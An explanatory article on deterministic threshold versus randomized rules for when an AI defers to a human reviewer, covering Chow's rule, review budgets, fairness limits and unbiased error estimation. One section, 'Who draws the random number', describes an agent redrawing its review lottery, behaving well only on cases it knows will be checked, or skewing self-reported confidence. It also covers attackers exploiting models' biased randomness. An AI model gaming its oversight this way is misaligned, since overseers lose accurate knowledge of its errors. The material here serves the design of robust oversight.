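# Randomized versus Deterministic Rules for When an AI Should Ask a Human

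## What are threshold rules and randomized rules for asking a human?

Many AI systems decide most cases alone and hand the rest to people, which is called deferral. A content filter sends some images to a moderator, and a program that reads chest X-rays leaves some to a radiologist. Each system needs a rule for choosing which cases to defer. Under a threshold rule, the system computes a score for each case, such as the estimated chance that its own answer is wrong, and asks a human exactly when the score passes a fixed value. A randomized rule asks with a stated probability, which may be the same for every case or vary with the score.

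Both kinds of rule are in commercial use. Amazon Augmented AI can send human reviewers low-confidence machine predictions or random samples of predictions, according to AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*. Amazon closed the service to new customers on July 30, 2026, but existing customers can still use it.

### One notation for both rules

Write x for a case and q(x) for the probability that the system asks a human about it. A threshold rule with score s(x) and threshold t allows only two values:

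q(x) = 1 if s(x) > t, and q(x) = 0 otherwise.

A randomized rule also allows values between 0 and 1. The simplest randomized rule uses the same value for every case. If q(x) = 0.05, for example, one case in twenty goes to a person on average. Another rule sets q(x) = s(x), so a case with a 30% estimated chance of error has a 30% chance of review. Some randomized rules keep q(x) above zero for every case, however confident the model is. The lowest value they allow is called the minimum ask probability.

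Writing q(x) out in full can expose gaps in a rule. AWS's *Use Human Loop Activation Conditions JSON Schema with Amazon Rekognition*, a manual page for image moderation, includes a configuration that combines a threshold rule with a randomized one. It sends reviewers all predictions of a certain label with confidence below 60 and 5% of those with confidence above 90. So q(x) is 1 below 60, 0.05 above 90, and 0 in between, where neither condition applies. Predictions with middling confidence therefore get less review than the most confident ones.

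In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) define a selection function c(x) as the probability that the model answers, so q(x) = 1 − c(x). They trace the basic model of the problem to C. K. Chow's 1970 work. Their setup includes threshold rules as a special case, so it allows a fair test of whether probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 ever help.

The ask rate is the share of cases that go to a human, or the average of q(x) over all cases. Much of the literature instead reports coverage, which is one minus the ask rate. A review budget is an upper limit on the ask rate. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) write this limit as P(r(X) = 1) ≤ β, where r(X) is 1 if the system defers and 0 otherwise. They include it because human experts have limited time.

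Under a threshold rule, the ask rate is the share of cases above t, so a run of hard cases leads to many requests unless someone moves the threshold. A flat randomized rule has the same expected ask rate for any mix of cases, but the actual number of requests varies by chance. With 10,000 cases and an independent 5% chance of asking on each, the expected number of requests is 500 and the standard deviation is about 22. An operator with a strict limit of 500 requests can instead wait for the full list of cases and draw exactly 500 at random.

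### What the score has to get right

Operators usually set a threshold by budget or by cost. To set it by budget, they might send the 500 cases with the highest uncertainty scores to review, and then only the ranking matters. Franc and colleagues accordingly define a proper uncertainty score as one that ranks cases in the same order as their true expected loss. To set it by cost, an operator whose reviews cost a twentieth as much as errors might ask whenever the estimated chance of error exceeds 5%. This works only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, of all the answers to which a calibrated model assigns 80% confidence, 80% are correct.

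A score can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had the model DeepSeek Flash answer 99 trivia questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Its mean estimate was 0.776, while its accuracy was 0.909. Yet a randomly chosen right answer had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one about 92% of the time. With a cost threshold on these estimates, the model would tend to ask too often, while a budget threshold would work fairly well. These figures are rough because the sample contained only nine errors. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a 2026 reliability audit, found a far larger error in the opposite direction, with language models' stated confidence on average 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. A cost threshold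 on such a score would hardly ever send a case to a human.

Confidence scores can also rank cases in the wrong order. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the remaining cases if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than all the cases above it combined. On film ratings split by date, a confidence signal based on the number of past observations violated this condition as often as random abstention did. The system had plenty of old observations, but tastes had changed since then.

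### Where the question arises

In selective prediction, also called classification with a reject option, a model may decline to answer. For example, a plant-identification app might return "not sure" for a blurred photograph. The theory covers how often the model declines and how often it errs when it answers, but not what happens to the cases the model declines.

Learning to defer also accounts for how well the human would do. The system learns to send a case to a human who is likely to do better on it than the model, as when an X-ray program passes a suspected pneumonia to a radiologist who reads such images more reliably. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) give the best rule for a fixed model, which is to defer when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c, the cost of calling the expert. Suppose the model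 has a 40% chance of misreading a very poor image and the radiologist has a 38% chance. A rule based only on the model's chance of error would probably send the image to the radiologist. With c at 5 percentage points, learning to defer would not, because the radiologist's chance of error is only 2 points lower.

In active learning, a model chooses which training examples a human labels. A spam filter, for instance, might ask its user to mark the few messages whose labels would improve it most. The aim is to match the accuracy of ordinary training with far fewer labels (Zhu and Nowak, 2022, *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*). Often the model picks from a fixed pool of unlabeled examples. In selective sampling, examples arrive in a stream and the model must decide at once whether to ask about each. *Online Learning* (Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2018) classes this as a form of online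 active learning.

### Two purposes of asking

An AI can ask a human in order to get the present case right or to learn something for later cases. Selective prediction and learning to defer are mostly used for the first purpose, and active learning for the second. A deployed system usually has both purposes, and the best cases to ask about can differ between them.

Asking a human helps with the present case if it prevents an error, which depends on how likely the model is to be wrong and how likely the human is to be right. It helps with later cases to the extent that the answer changes what the model predicts or what its overseers believe. When an image's true label is close to a coin flip given everything the model can observe, a radiologist who also has the patient's history may be able to settle the case. But the model learns very little from that label, since the next image just like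 it may have the opposite one. Zhu and Nowak describe a tendency of active learning methods to request labels for such noisy examples, and they use abstention to avoid it.

When a model is confident about a case, giving it a 1% chance of error, reviewing that case will usually correct nothing. But reviewing a few hundred such cases can show whether the true error rate is 1% or 6%. AWS accordingly recommends randomly sampling from all predictions to audit a model, and using a confidence condition to catch doubtful predictions.

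### Designed, apparent and accidental randomness

A rule is random by design when someone has chosen the probabilities q(x) and a random number generator applies them. Two other things look similar to an outside observer.

A threshold rule can look random to anyone who cannot see the score. Suppose a clerk uses a refund system that escalates one request in twenty, with the threshold set at a score of 0.05. Two requests that look identical to the clerk may score 0.049 and 0.051, and only the second goes to a supervisor. Anyone who can see the scores can predict this with certainty. Even when the scores are hidden, requests far below the threshold have no chance of review.

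Accidental randomness comes from how language models run. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a customer support agent that, given the same message, may recommend escalation to a human on one run and check the account status on another. One cause is that language models usually pick each word by a random draw. Turning off the draw does not remove all the variation. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times and found that word probabilities shifted between runs. This happens because rounding errors depend on the order of the arithmetic, which depends on what else the chip is processing.

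Several measurements show how this reaches decisions about review:

- Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026), in *Beyond Unit Tests*, had AI graders mark the same 23 student notebooks five times. The graders labeled their confidence low, medium or high, and staff can use those labels to decide what to check first. Between runs 7.9% of the labels changed for the model gpt-5 and 9.7% for gpt-5-mini. None changed for gpt-4.1, which allows users to switch random word choice off.
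- In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), two nominally identical runs of GPT-5.4 over 1,131 research records disagreed on 94 of them (8.3%) about whether to keep the record. The totals hardly differed.
- Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded only the question about confidence. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

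Such noise turns the sharp step in q(x) at the threshold into a slope, since a case that crosses the threshold on one run in five has an effective q(x) of 0.2. The slope is narrow where researchers have measured it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that over five runs of a grading model with a cut-off of 0.5, about 3% of verdicts on one dataset changed at least once, all on cases whose average score was within 0.1 of the cut-off. Fu and colleagues likewise found that probabilities near 0 or 1 barely move. Accidental noise is therefore a poor substitute for a designed rule, because it reshuffles the borderline cases but gives the confident ones no real chance of review. Its probabilities are also unknown, and an analyst needs them for inverse-probability weighting, which counts each reviewed case as one divided by its chance of review so that the reviewed cases represent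 all cases.

### Who draws the random number

Telling a language model to ask a human in, say, one case out of ten does not randomize its requests. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for single random draws, 1,000 times for each of 15 distributions, including a weighted coin. Ten of the models matched none of the distributions. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports tests in which a model returned "heads" for 85% of its coin flips and the number 7 for 97% of its picks from 1 to 10. If that model were told to pick a number from 1 to 10 and ask for help on a 3, it would almost never ask.

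An opponent can use this bias. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random each time. An attacker who knows the frequencies attacks the least inspected server and succeeds with probability 1 − min pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of inspections that server i gets. That probability is 75% when the draw is truly uniform, but it was between 96.6% and 99.9% against the models. The same researchers found that frontier models can turn a random seed supplied from outside into draws from simple distributions. A simpler fix is to use ordinary code that draws a number between 0 and 1 and sends the case to a human if the number is below q(x).

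Good random numbers are not enough if the agent has a reason to avoid review. An agent that controls the draw could repeat it until the result suits it. If it learns the result early, it could behave well on just the cases that will be reviewed. These risks are reasons for the overseer to make the draw, and to make it late. Election audits follow this pattern. Colorado officials roll 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting to create a 20-digit seed (Colorado Department of State, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025). They meet on the 13th day after Election Day (Colorado Secretary of State, *Notice of Public Meeting to Establish the Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*, 2025), when voters have already cast their ballots. Open-source software uses the seed to pick the ballots to audit, and the state publishes the seed so that anyone can check the selection by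 repeating it.

An AI overseer can copy most of this by making the random draw only after the agent has committed to an answer or a proposed action, and before anyone carries the action out. Amazon's service has a similar, modest safeguard because sending the same image again does not produce a new draw. These measures don't protect the score, so if q(x) depends on a confidence figure that the agent itself reports, the agent can still influence its own chance of review.

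### A running example

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 cases a day and its operator can pay for 500 human reviews, a review budget of 5%. The reviewers are always right. The cases fall into three groups:

| Group | Cases per day | Chance that the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 9,000 | 1% |
| Medium risk | 900 | 10% |
| High risk | 100 | 50% |

Assuming perfect reviewers is unrealistic, but it simplifies the arithmetic and makes asking where the model is weak the same as asking where the human is stronger. Much still depends on whether the system's score separates the three groups, which this assumption does not settle.

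The first criterion for choosing between the rules is how many errors remain after the 500 reviews. The second is how much the model can learn from the answers and how well people can use them to estimate its true error rate. If an agent acts in the world and can ask a mentor (a human who chooses the action for it), it also matters whether the agent asks before making a mistake that nobody can undo. Another criterion is how well the rule resists manipulation, either by outsiders or by a strategic agent, one that changes its behavior or its reports in response to the rule because the outcome matters to it. Overseers must also be able to predict and explain the requests, and reviewers must stay attentive. Finally, the record of real handoffs in medical screening and in AI agents provides a check on the theory.

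## If the chances of error are known, can chance improve on a threshold?

If an operator knows how likely the model and the human are to be wrong on every case, chance can improve accuracy on the present cases only by breaking ties. The best rule is a threshold, with a random draw among any cases that land exactly on it. The first proof of this came from work on machines that read printed characters.

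### Chow's rule

In 1957 C. K. Chow studied how a machine should read characters distorted by poor printing and electrical noise. The machine could name a character or reject the image. Chow's paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), describes a decision rule as a list of probabilities, one for each possible character and one for rejection, so the candidates included randomized rules. But the rule with the lowest expected loss is "nonrandomized", meaning that each of its probabilities is 0 or 1.

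Suppose a correct reading carries a loss of w₁, a rejection w₂ and a misreading w₃. Chow's formulas imply that the machine should reject an image when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds (w₂ − w₁)/(w₃ − w₁). If a correct reading carries no loss and a misreading carries a loss of 1, this threshold equals the loss from a rejection, c. Under this result, now known as Chow's rule, the machine should ask a human when the chance of error exceeds the loss from asking divided by the loss from an error.

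The rule doesn't require the exact chance of error. At c = 0.2, the system only has to determine whether its best label has more than a 0.8 chance of being right, as Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). The decision is the same whether that chance is 0.88 or 0.96. The score can also be put on a different scale, as long as the threshold changes with it. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) passes the score through an exponential function before applying a threshold, and gets the same decisions as Chow's rule for any cost.

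Chow gave every rejection of the same character the same cost, whatever the image looked like. That works if the reviewer is always right, but real reviewers find some cases harder than others. Learning to defer accounts for this by comparing c with the model's chance of error minus the human's. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues show in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022) that Chow's rule is the special case in which using the expert has the same expected cost for every input.

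A human can help less on a case where the model is more likely to err, because the human may be likely to err on it too. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of misreading a smudged form and a clerk has a 45% chance, while on a form with an unusual layout the chances are 10% and 1%. Asking the clerk reduces the chance of error by 5 percentage points on the smudged form and by 9 on the other. If the clerk's fee is equivalent to 7 points, only the form with the unusual layout should go to the clerk.

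### Why probabilities between 0 and 1 do not help

Write e(x) for the chance that the model is wrong on case x, h(x) for the human's chance of error, and c for the fee. If the system asks with probability q(x), the expected cost of the case is

q(x)·[h(x) + c] + [1 − q(x)]·e(x) = e(x) − q(x)·[e(x) − h(x) − c].

The last bracket is the net gain from asking. It does not depend on q(x), so the expected cost is a straight line in q(x) and is lowest at q(x) = 0 or q(x) = 1. The best choice is q(x) = 1 if the net gain is positive and q(x) = 0 if it is negative. If the net gain is zero, every probability does equally well. For example, with a 10% chance of error, a perfect reviewer and a fee of 4 points, always asking costs 4 points on average, never asking costs 10, and asking on the toss of a fair coin costs 7.

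Franc and colleagues show the same result for any loss function. If each request carries a fixed penalty, at least one optimal rule is deterministic. When asking and not asking have the same expected loss, a rule can ask with any probability and still be optimal.

The argument also covers randomized rules that look more sensible than a coin toss, such as asking with probability equal to the estimated chance of error. That rule is the same as drawing a new threshold at random between 0 and 1 for each case and asking if the estimate exceeds it. Its expected cost is therefore an average of the expected costs of many threshold rules, so it cannot be lower than that of the best one. In the running example, this rule makes 230 requests a day on average and catches about 35 errors. Using 230 requests on the 100 high-risk cases and 130 of the medium-risk ones would catch 63.

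This argument assumes that the loss from each case depends only on what happens to that case. If human answers improve later predictions, or if someone changes their behavior in response to the rule, the total loss is no longer a sum of separate terms, each linear in the probability of asking about one case.

### Adding a review budget

Many operators cannot say how much error a request must prevent to be worthwhile, but do know how many reviewers they have. With a limited budget of requests, asking about one case leaves fewer requests for the others. The best rule still has nearly the same form. Suppose a rule sometimes asks about a case where the human removes 10 points of error, but does not always ask about another where the human removes 50. Moving some probability of asking from the first case to the second prevents more errors with the same expected number of requests. The operator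 can repeat such swaps until q(x) = 1 for every case above some level of gain and q(x) = 0 for every case below it. Only cases exactly at that level can have a q(x) between 0 and 1.

With the perfect reviewers of the running example, the gain from a review equals the model's chance of error. The 100 high-risk cases come first and use 100 of the 500 requests. The remaining 400 requests go to the 900 medium-risk cases, which all have a 10% chance of error, so each gets a review with probability 4/9. The table compares this rule with flat random asking and with the two pure threshold rules on either side of it. The AI makes an average of 230 errors a day before review.

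| Rule | High-risk requests | Medium-risk requests | Low-risk requests | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask on 5% of all cases at random | 5 | 45 | 450 | 11.5 | 218.5 |
| Threshold just above 10% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 180 |
| Threshold at 10%, with a 4/9 chance for ties | 100 | 400 | 0 | 90 | 140 |
| Threshold just below 10% (over budget) | 100 | 900 | 0 | 140 | 90 |

The threshold with random tie-breaking catches almost eight times as many errors as asking at random with equal probability for every case. Nearly all of that advantage comes from ranking the cases by their chance of error. The random tie-breaking adds only the 400 requests that a pure threshold would leave unused.

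Franc and colleagues prove that this form is optimal in general. They consider three versions of the operator's problem, which fix the cost of a rejection, the error rate among the cases the model answers, or the share of cases it answers. All three have the same kind of solution: the model answers if its expected loss is below a threshold, declines if it is above, and answers with a fixed probability if it is exactly on it. When the operator fixes the share of cases to answer, ω, the probability of answering a tied case is

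(ω − share of cases below the threshold) / (share of cases on the threshold).

In the running example this is (0.95 − 0.90)/0.09 = 5/9, which leaves the 4/9 chance of review in the table.

An operator could instead promise customers that at most 1.5% of the AI's unreviewed answers are wrong, and have the AI ask for review as rarely as that promise allows. Because the AI is wrong on only 1% of the 9,000 low-risk cases, it can answer all of them and some medium-risk ones. Under Franc and colleagues' formula for this version, the AI answers a medium-risk case with probability about 0.59. Humans then review about 471 cases a day, including all 100 high-risk ones.

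The best rule needs chance only when cases tie at the threshold. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) proves this for models that choose between two labels and may abstain on a limited share of cases. If the scores vary continuously, some threshold uses up the allowance exactly, and the best rule is deterministic. If many cases share one score, the best rule randomizes only among those on the boundary. Chow had already solved the continuous version in 1957 by choosing a constant that makes the abstention rate equal the permitted rate. That is impossible when a large group of cases sits on the boundary. In the running example, no threshold gives an ask rate of exactly 5%, because the rate jumps from 1% to 10%.

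How often the coin matters therefore depends on how fine the scores are. Scores with many decimal places rarely tie. But if a language model rates its confidence only as low, medium or high, every case falls into one of three tied groups, and the budget for asking a human will usually run out partway through one of them.

The budget and cost versions are closely related, since a threshold that meets a budget also implies how bad a request is relative to an error. In the running example, an operator who allows exactly 500 requests is acting as if a request were 10% as bad as an error. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) derives a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) uses it to show that the slope of the tradeoff curve at any point equals the threshold there. The first requests therefore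 remove the most error, and later ones remove less. In the example, a request removes half an error at first, then a tenth, and then a hundredth.

With a fixed cost, the operator knows the threshold in advance, but with a budget, the operator has to estimate it from data because, as Shekhar and colleagues point out, it depends on how common each level of risk is. Unlabeled cases are enough for this estimate, so nobody has to review any cases to find the threshold.

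### Why the best deterministic rule can be hard to find

Ties cause a stranger problem when cases come in large identical groups. Imagine that a benefits office receives 10,000 forms a day and can review 500. Three recurring types of form cause trouble, and the AI cannot distinguish between forms of the same type:

| Type | Forms per day | Chance that the AI is wrong | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
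| A | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| B | 250 | 46% | 115 |
| C | 250 | 44% | 110 |

A deterministic rule that uses only a form's type must send all forms of that type to review or none. A threshold rule starts with type A and then can't fit all of type B within the limit of 500 reviews, so it catches 150 errors. Choosing types B and C instead uses exactly 500 reviews and catches 225 errors, even though it skips the riskiest forms. A randomized rule that reviews all of type A and each form of type B with probability 0.8 catches 242.

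Finding the best deterministic choice here means fitting indivisible items into limited space, which is the knapsack problem. In *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, Charusaie and Samadi (2024) use this resemblance to prove that finding the best deterministic deferral rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all large instances efficiently. They convert any knapsack problem into a deferral problem in which each item becomes a type of case. The item's weight determines how common the type is, its value divided by its weight determines how often the model is wrong on it, and the size of the knapsack determines the review budget. A fast method that always found the best deterministic rule could therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly, and the knapsack problem is known to be NP-hard.

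Earlier hardness results for learning to defer, including one by Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, concerned the search for the best rule within a restricted family, such as linear models. Charusaie and Samadi put no restriction on the rule, and the difficulty in their result comes entirely from the sizes of the groups.

Allowing probabilities removes this difficulty. The items become divisible, and the best way to fill the knapsack is to start with those that have the most value per unit of weight and cut the last one to fit. In deferral, value per unit of weight is the chance of error, so the procedure is a threshold rule that decides cases in the last group at random. More generally, Charusaie and Samadi assign each case a list of probabilities, one for each label the model could give and one for deferral. Average accuracy and the ask rate are both linear in these probabilities, so finding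 the best rule is a linear program.

They solve this program with a generalization of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The original lemma, from 1933, concerns statistical tests. It shows that the test with the best chance of detecting an effect, for a given rate of false alarms, applies a threshold to the ratio of two likelihoods. The generalized version allows more than two actions and several constraints at once. It gives each constraint i a price kᵢ, and the system then picks the action with the highest value of

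expected accuracy − Σ kᵢ × (the action's contribution to constraint i).

The system needs to randomize only when two actions tie for best. If the only constraint is a review budget, deferring counts as 1 toward it and predicting any label counts as 0. The system then defers when the human's chance of being right, minus k, exceeds the model's. This is the learning-to-defer rule from above with k in place of the fee c. The operator can find k by a simple search because the ask rate never rises as k increases.

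Setting a penalty for each request is not always enough to meet the budget, though. Charusaie and Samadi give the example of a model that guesses, with a 50% chance of error on every case, and a human who is always right. If the penalty for a request is less than half the penalty for an error, the system should defer every case, and if it is more than half, none. At exactly half, deferring and not deferring are equally good for every case, so a system that may defer only a tenth of them needs some other way to choose which ones.

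The hardness result has little effect on an operator with a list of distinct cases. In a sample of n different cases, each has the same weight, 1/n, so choosing which to defer is not a packing problem. Charusaie and Samadi prove that the best deterministic rule for that sample is to rank the cases by how much the human improves on the model and defer from the top until the budget runs out. Its error rate is at most 1/n higher than that of the best randomized rule, because randomizing can add only a fraction of one more review. With 10,000 cases a day, this is at most one extra error a day. When the budget is a whole number of cases, such as 500, the two rules have the same error rate.

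### Fairness constraints

Randomizing can help more when the operator also limits how differently the system may treat two groups of people. Common limits restrict the gap in approval rates between the groups, either among everyone (demographic parity) or only among people who deserve approval (equality of opportunity).

Such gaps can appear even if the model and the human are each fair on their own. Charusaie and Samadi describe four equally common types of people, two in each of two groups, all of whom deserve a positive decision. The model approves the first type in each group and rejects the second. The human does the opposite in group 1 and agrees with the model in group 2, so each of them approves half of each group. The most accurate team leaves the first type in group 1 to the model and sends the second type to the human, so everyone in group 1 is approved. Deferral changes nothing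 in group 2, where half of the people are still wrongly rejected. The gap in approval rates between the groups therefore rises from 0 to 50 percentage points.

Suppose the law allows a gap of at most 20 points. A deterministic rule based on type can give group 1 an approval rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, and the best of these within the limit is 50%. A randomized rule can defer 40% of the second type in group 1, which raises the group's approval rate to 70% and accuracy over both groups from 50% to 60%. This gain is much larger than any from randomizing under a plain review budget with distinct cases. But it depends on the types being indivisible, because a deterministic rule that could use some further detail to pick out 40% of the second type would do equally well.

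When types are finer, the generalized Neyman–Pearson lemma again gives thresholds, but they differ by group. For demographic parity, Charusaie and Samadi find that the deferral rule also depends on how likely the human is to decide in the person's favor. The operator therefore has to choose the model's decision threshold and the deferral rule together, and needs to know each person's group.

They tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset of 7,214 criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, with human assessments for 1,000 cases. It reached smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants than two earlier methods, though it was not necessarily more accurate when the gap did not matter. On census income data with a simulated human expert, it kept the gaps within the chosen limits on new cases. These experiments support the thresholds and weights but provide little evidence for randomizing,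 because the published algorithm's final step picks the action with the highest probability, which makes the rule deterministic.

### Is it fair to decide by coin?

A natural objection to randomized rules is that they treat identical people differently. In the running example, 900 people have the same risk of a wrong decision, but only 400 get a human review. If the decisions concern benefits or parole, the other 500 may well ask why no human reviewed their cases.

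Under a budget, however, a deterministic rule has the same problem. Unless the operator reviews all 900 people, which doubles the budget, or none, which leaves 40 more errors a day, it has to divide them somehow. Reviewing the first 400 of them to apply each day would be deterministic and as accurate as using a coin. Similarly, in Charusaie and Samadi's example of the guessing model, deferring each case with probability b and deferring a fixed set that makes up a share b of all cases both leave an error rate of (1 − b)/2. Fairness is still some reason to prefer the coin, because it gives all 900 people the same chance of a review, while a rule based on time of day favors people who can apply in the morning.

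This reply works for ties under a budget but is weaker for the randomization that fairness constraints require. In the approval example, 60% of the second type in group 1 get a wrong rejection that a human would have corrected, even though reviewers may have time to spare. This helps nobody in group 2. The random draw holds down group 1's success rate, and a person who loses the draw has a stronger complaint than someone who misses out because reviewers are scarce. Improving the model or the human on group 2 would be a better remedy where possible.

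If an AI asks for human review at random, with the same probability in every case, a person with a 50% risk of a wrong decision gets no more protection than a person with a 1% risk.

### Knowing the chances of error

All these results assume that the operator knows the true chance of error on each case. Chow warned in 1957 that "a realistic estimate of noise statistics is not easy to obtain". *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that the probabilities in Chow's analysis are usually unknown in real problems. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

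Chow's 1970 relation lets an operator calculate the error rate without checking any answers, but only if the probabilities are right. In the running example, lowering the threshold from just above 10% to just below it adds 900 requests, so those cases must contain about 90 errors. Fukunaga and Kessell tried this approach in 1972, in a paper that Agrawala's volume also reprints. When they had to estimate their model's parameters from samples, the method underestimated the error rate.

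Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the extra loss from using estimated chances of error is at most a constant multiple of the average size of the mistakes in those estimates, so small mistakes do limited damage. To apply that bound, an operator has to know how large the mistakes are, and cannot learn this from the model's own scores.

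## What does a threshold leave unseen, and what can random requests reveal?

Human answers can show how far off the model's estimated chances of error are, but only for the kinds of cases that humans review. Under a threshold rule, humans never review cases where the model is confident. In the running example, the best rule for catching errors leaves all 9,000 low-risk cases unreviewed. If the AI were wrong on 6% of them instead of 1%, it would make 540 errors a day instead of 90, and the reviewers' records would look the same.

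The reviewed cases don't represent the rest. Reviewers find about 90 errors in 500 cases, a rate of 18%, while the rate over all 10,000 cases is 2.3%.

### The selective labels problem

Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases get a correct answer, or label. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the formal version to work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, verification bias, in which estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong because doctors confirm the diagnosis in only some patients. Bail is another common example, and it appears in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026). A court finds out whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if a judge releases that person.

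Threshold deferral leaves the model's most confident cases unlabeled, so mistaken confidence can sustain itself. If the model wrongly gives some type of case a low chance of error, the low score keeps those cases away from the reviewers who could correct it. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the same loop in systems where a fast component decides which candidate actions a slower one executes. Randomizing among the candidates that pass does not break the loop, because rejected candidates still have no chance of execution. One remedy in the paper is to audit rejected candidates at a known rate that does not depend on their scores.

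Without an audit, an operator can only calculate a range for the error rate. In the running example, the 400 medium-risk reviews are a random draw from their group, so the operator can use them to estimate about 90 errors among all 900. Reviewers also find about 50 errors in the high-risk group. But the low-risk group could contain anywhere from 0 to 9,000 errors, which puts the overall rate between 1.4% and 91.4%. The upper end is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about low-risk cases. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates similar ranges for the risk of extreme losses.

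*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses two assumptions to narrow a range of possible answers to a single one. Every kind of case must have some chance of being observed, and among cases with the same recorded features, the observed ones must resemble the others. Random selection satisfies the second assumption because the draws don't depend on the case, whereas a judge can violate it by reacting to something not in the file.

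### Counting each reviewed case by its chance of review

If low-risk cases have no chance of being reviewed, no method can estimate their error rate from the reviewed cases alone. Any method would give the same answer whether that rate was 1% or 6%, so it would be wrong in at least one of those situations. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) allows an exception only under strong assumptions about how the model behaves as a whole.

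If every case has a chance above zero and the system records it, inverse-probability weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. Let yᵢ be 1 if the AI is wrong on case i and 0 if it is right. Let qᵢ be the chance of review, and let Rᵢ be 1 if a human reviews the case and 0 otherwise. With n cases, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ Rᵢyᵢ/qᵢ.

An error in a group with a 5% chance of review therefore counts as 20 errors, standing for itself and 19 others that reviewers probably missed. The proof takes two lines:

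E[Rᵢyᵢ/qᵢ] = yᵢ·E[Rᵢ]/qᵢ = yᵢ·qᵢ/qᵢ = yᵢ

E[estimate] = (1/n) Σ yᵢ, which is the true error rate.

The proof holds regardless of how good the AI's scores are, but it requires the recorded probabilities to be the ones the system actually used.

Small probabilities are valid but make the estimate noisy. If the draws are independent, its variance is

(1/n²) Σ yᵢ(1/qᵢ − 1).

An error with a 50% chance of review adds 1 to this sum, one with a 1% chance adds 99, and one with a 0.1% chance adds 999. In the running example, a flat 5% chance of review gives the estimate a standard deviation of 0.66 percentage points around the true rate of 2.3%. If the operator instead reviews every high-risk case, gives each low-risk case a 1% chance and spends the rest of the budget on medium-risk cases, the standard deviation rises to 0.95 points. On about 40% of days reviewers find no low-risk errors, and on the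 other days each one they find adds a percentage point to the estimate.

With a 0.1% chance for low-risk cases, the standard deviation is 3.0 points, larger than the error rate. On about eleven days out of twelve, the estimate is close to 1.4%. On the other days, a single low-risk error counts as 1,000 errors and pushes the estimate above 11%. The estimate is right on average, but a manager looking at one day's figure would almost always be misled. Pooling days makes the estimate more precise if the error rate is stable. Over 30 days, the standard deviation with a 1% chance is 0.17 points.

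Large weights can also disrupt training, as in importance-weighted active learning, which weights examples in the same way. Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, built a dataset in which one heavily weighted outlier often disrupted a classifier, although they found the effect hard to produce deliberately.

When cases are drawn independently, the number of reviews varies by chance, which also adds to the variance of the estimate, according to *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026). The paper uses conditional Poisson sampling to fix this, which in effect keeps only the sets of draws that contain the intended number of cases. An operator can then give cases unequal chances of review and still make exactly 500 requests.

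### Active statistical inference

The estimate gets more precise if it also uses the model's predictions. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, start from a prediction f(x) of the quantity of interest, which could be the estimated chance that the AI is wrong. Their estimate of the average is

(1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) + Rᵢ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/qᵢ].

The first term accepts the prediction for every case, and the second uses the reviewed cases to correct it. The estimate is unbiased for the same reason as before. When the predictions are good, the large weights multiply small corrections, so they do less harm. The variance is

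(1/n)·{Var(y) + E[(y − f(x))²·(1/q(x) − 1)]}.

The review rule affects only the last term. For a given budget, the variance is lowest when

q(x) is proportional to √E[(y − f(x))² | x],

which is the typical size of the prediction's error on cases like x. Zrnic and Candès also prove that the usual confidence intervals are valid in large samples, so a 90% interval contains the true value about 90% of the time. Bad scores make the intervals wider but do not invalidate them.

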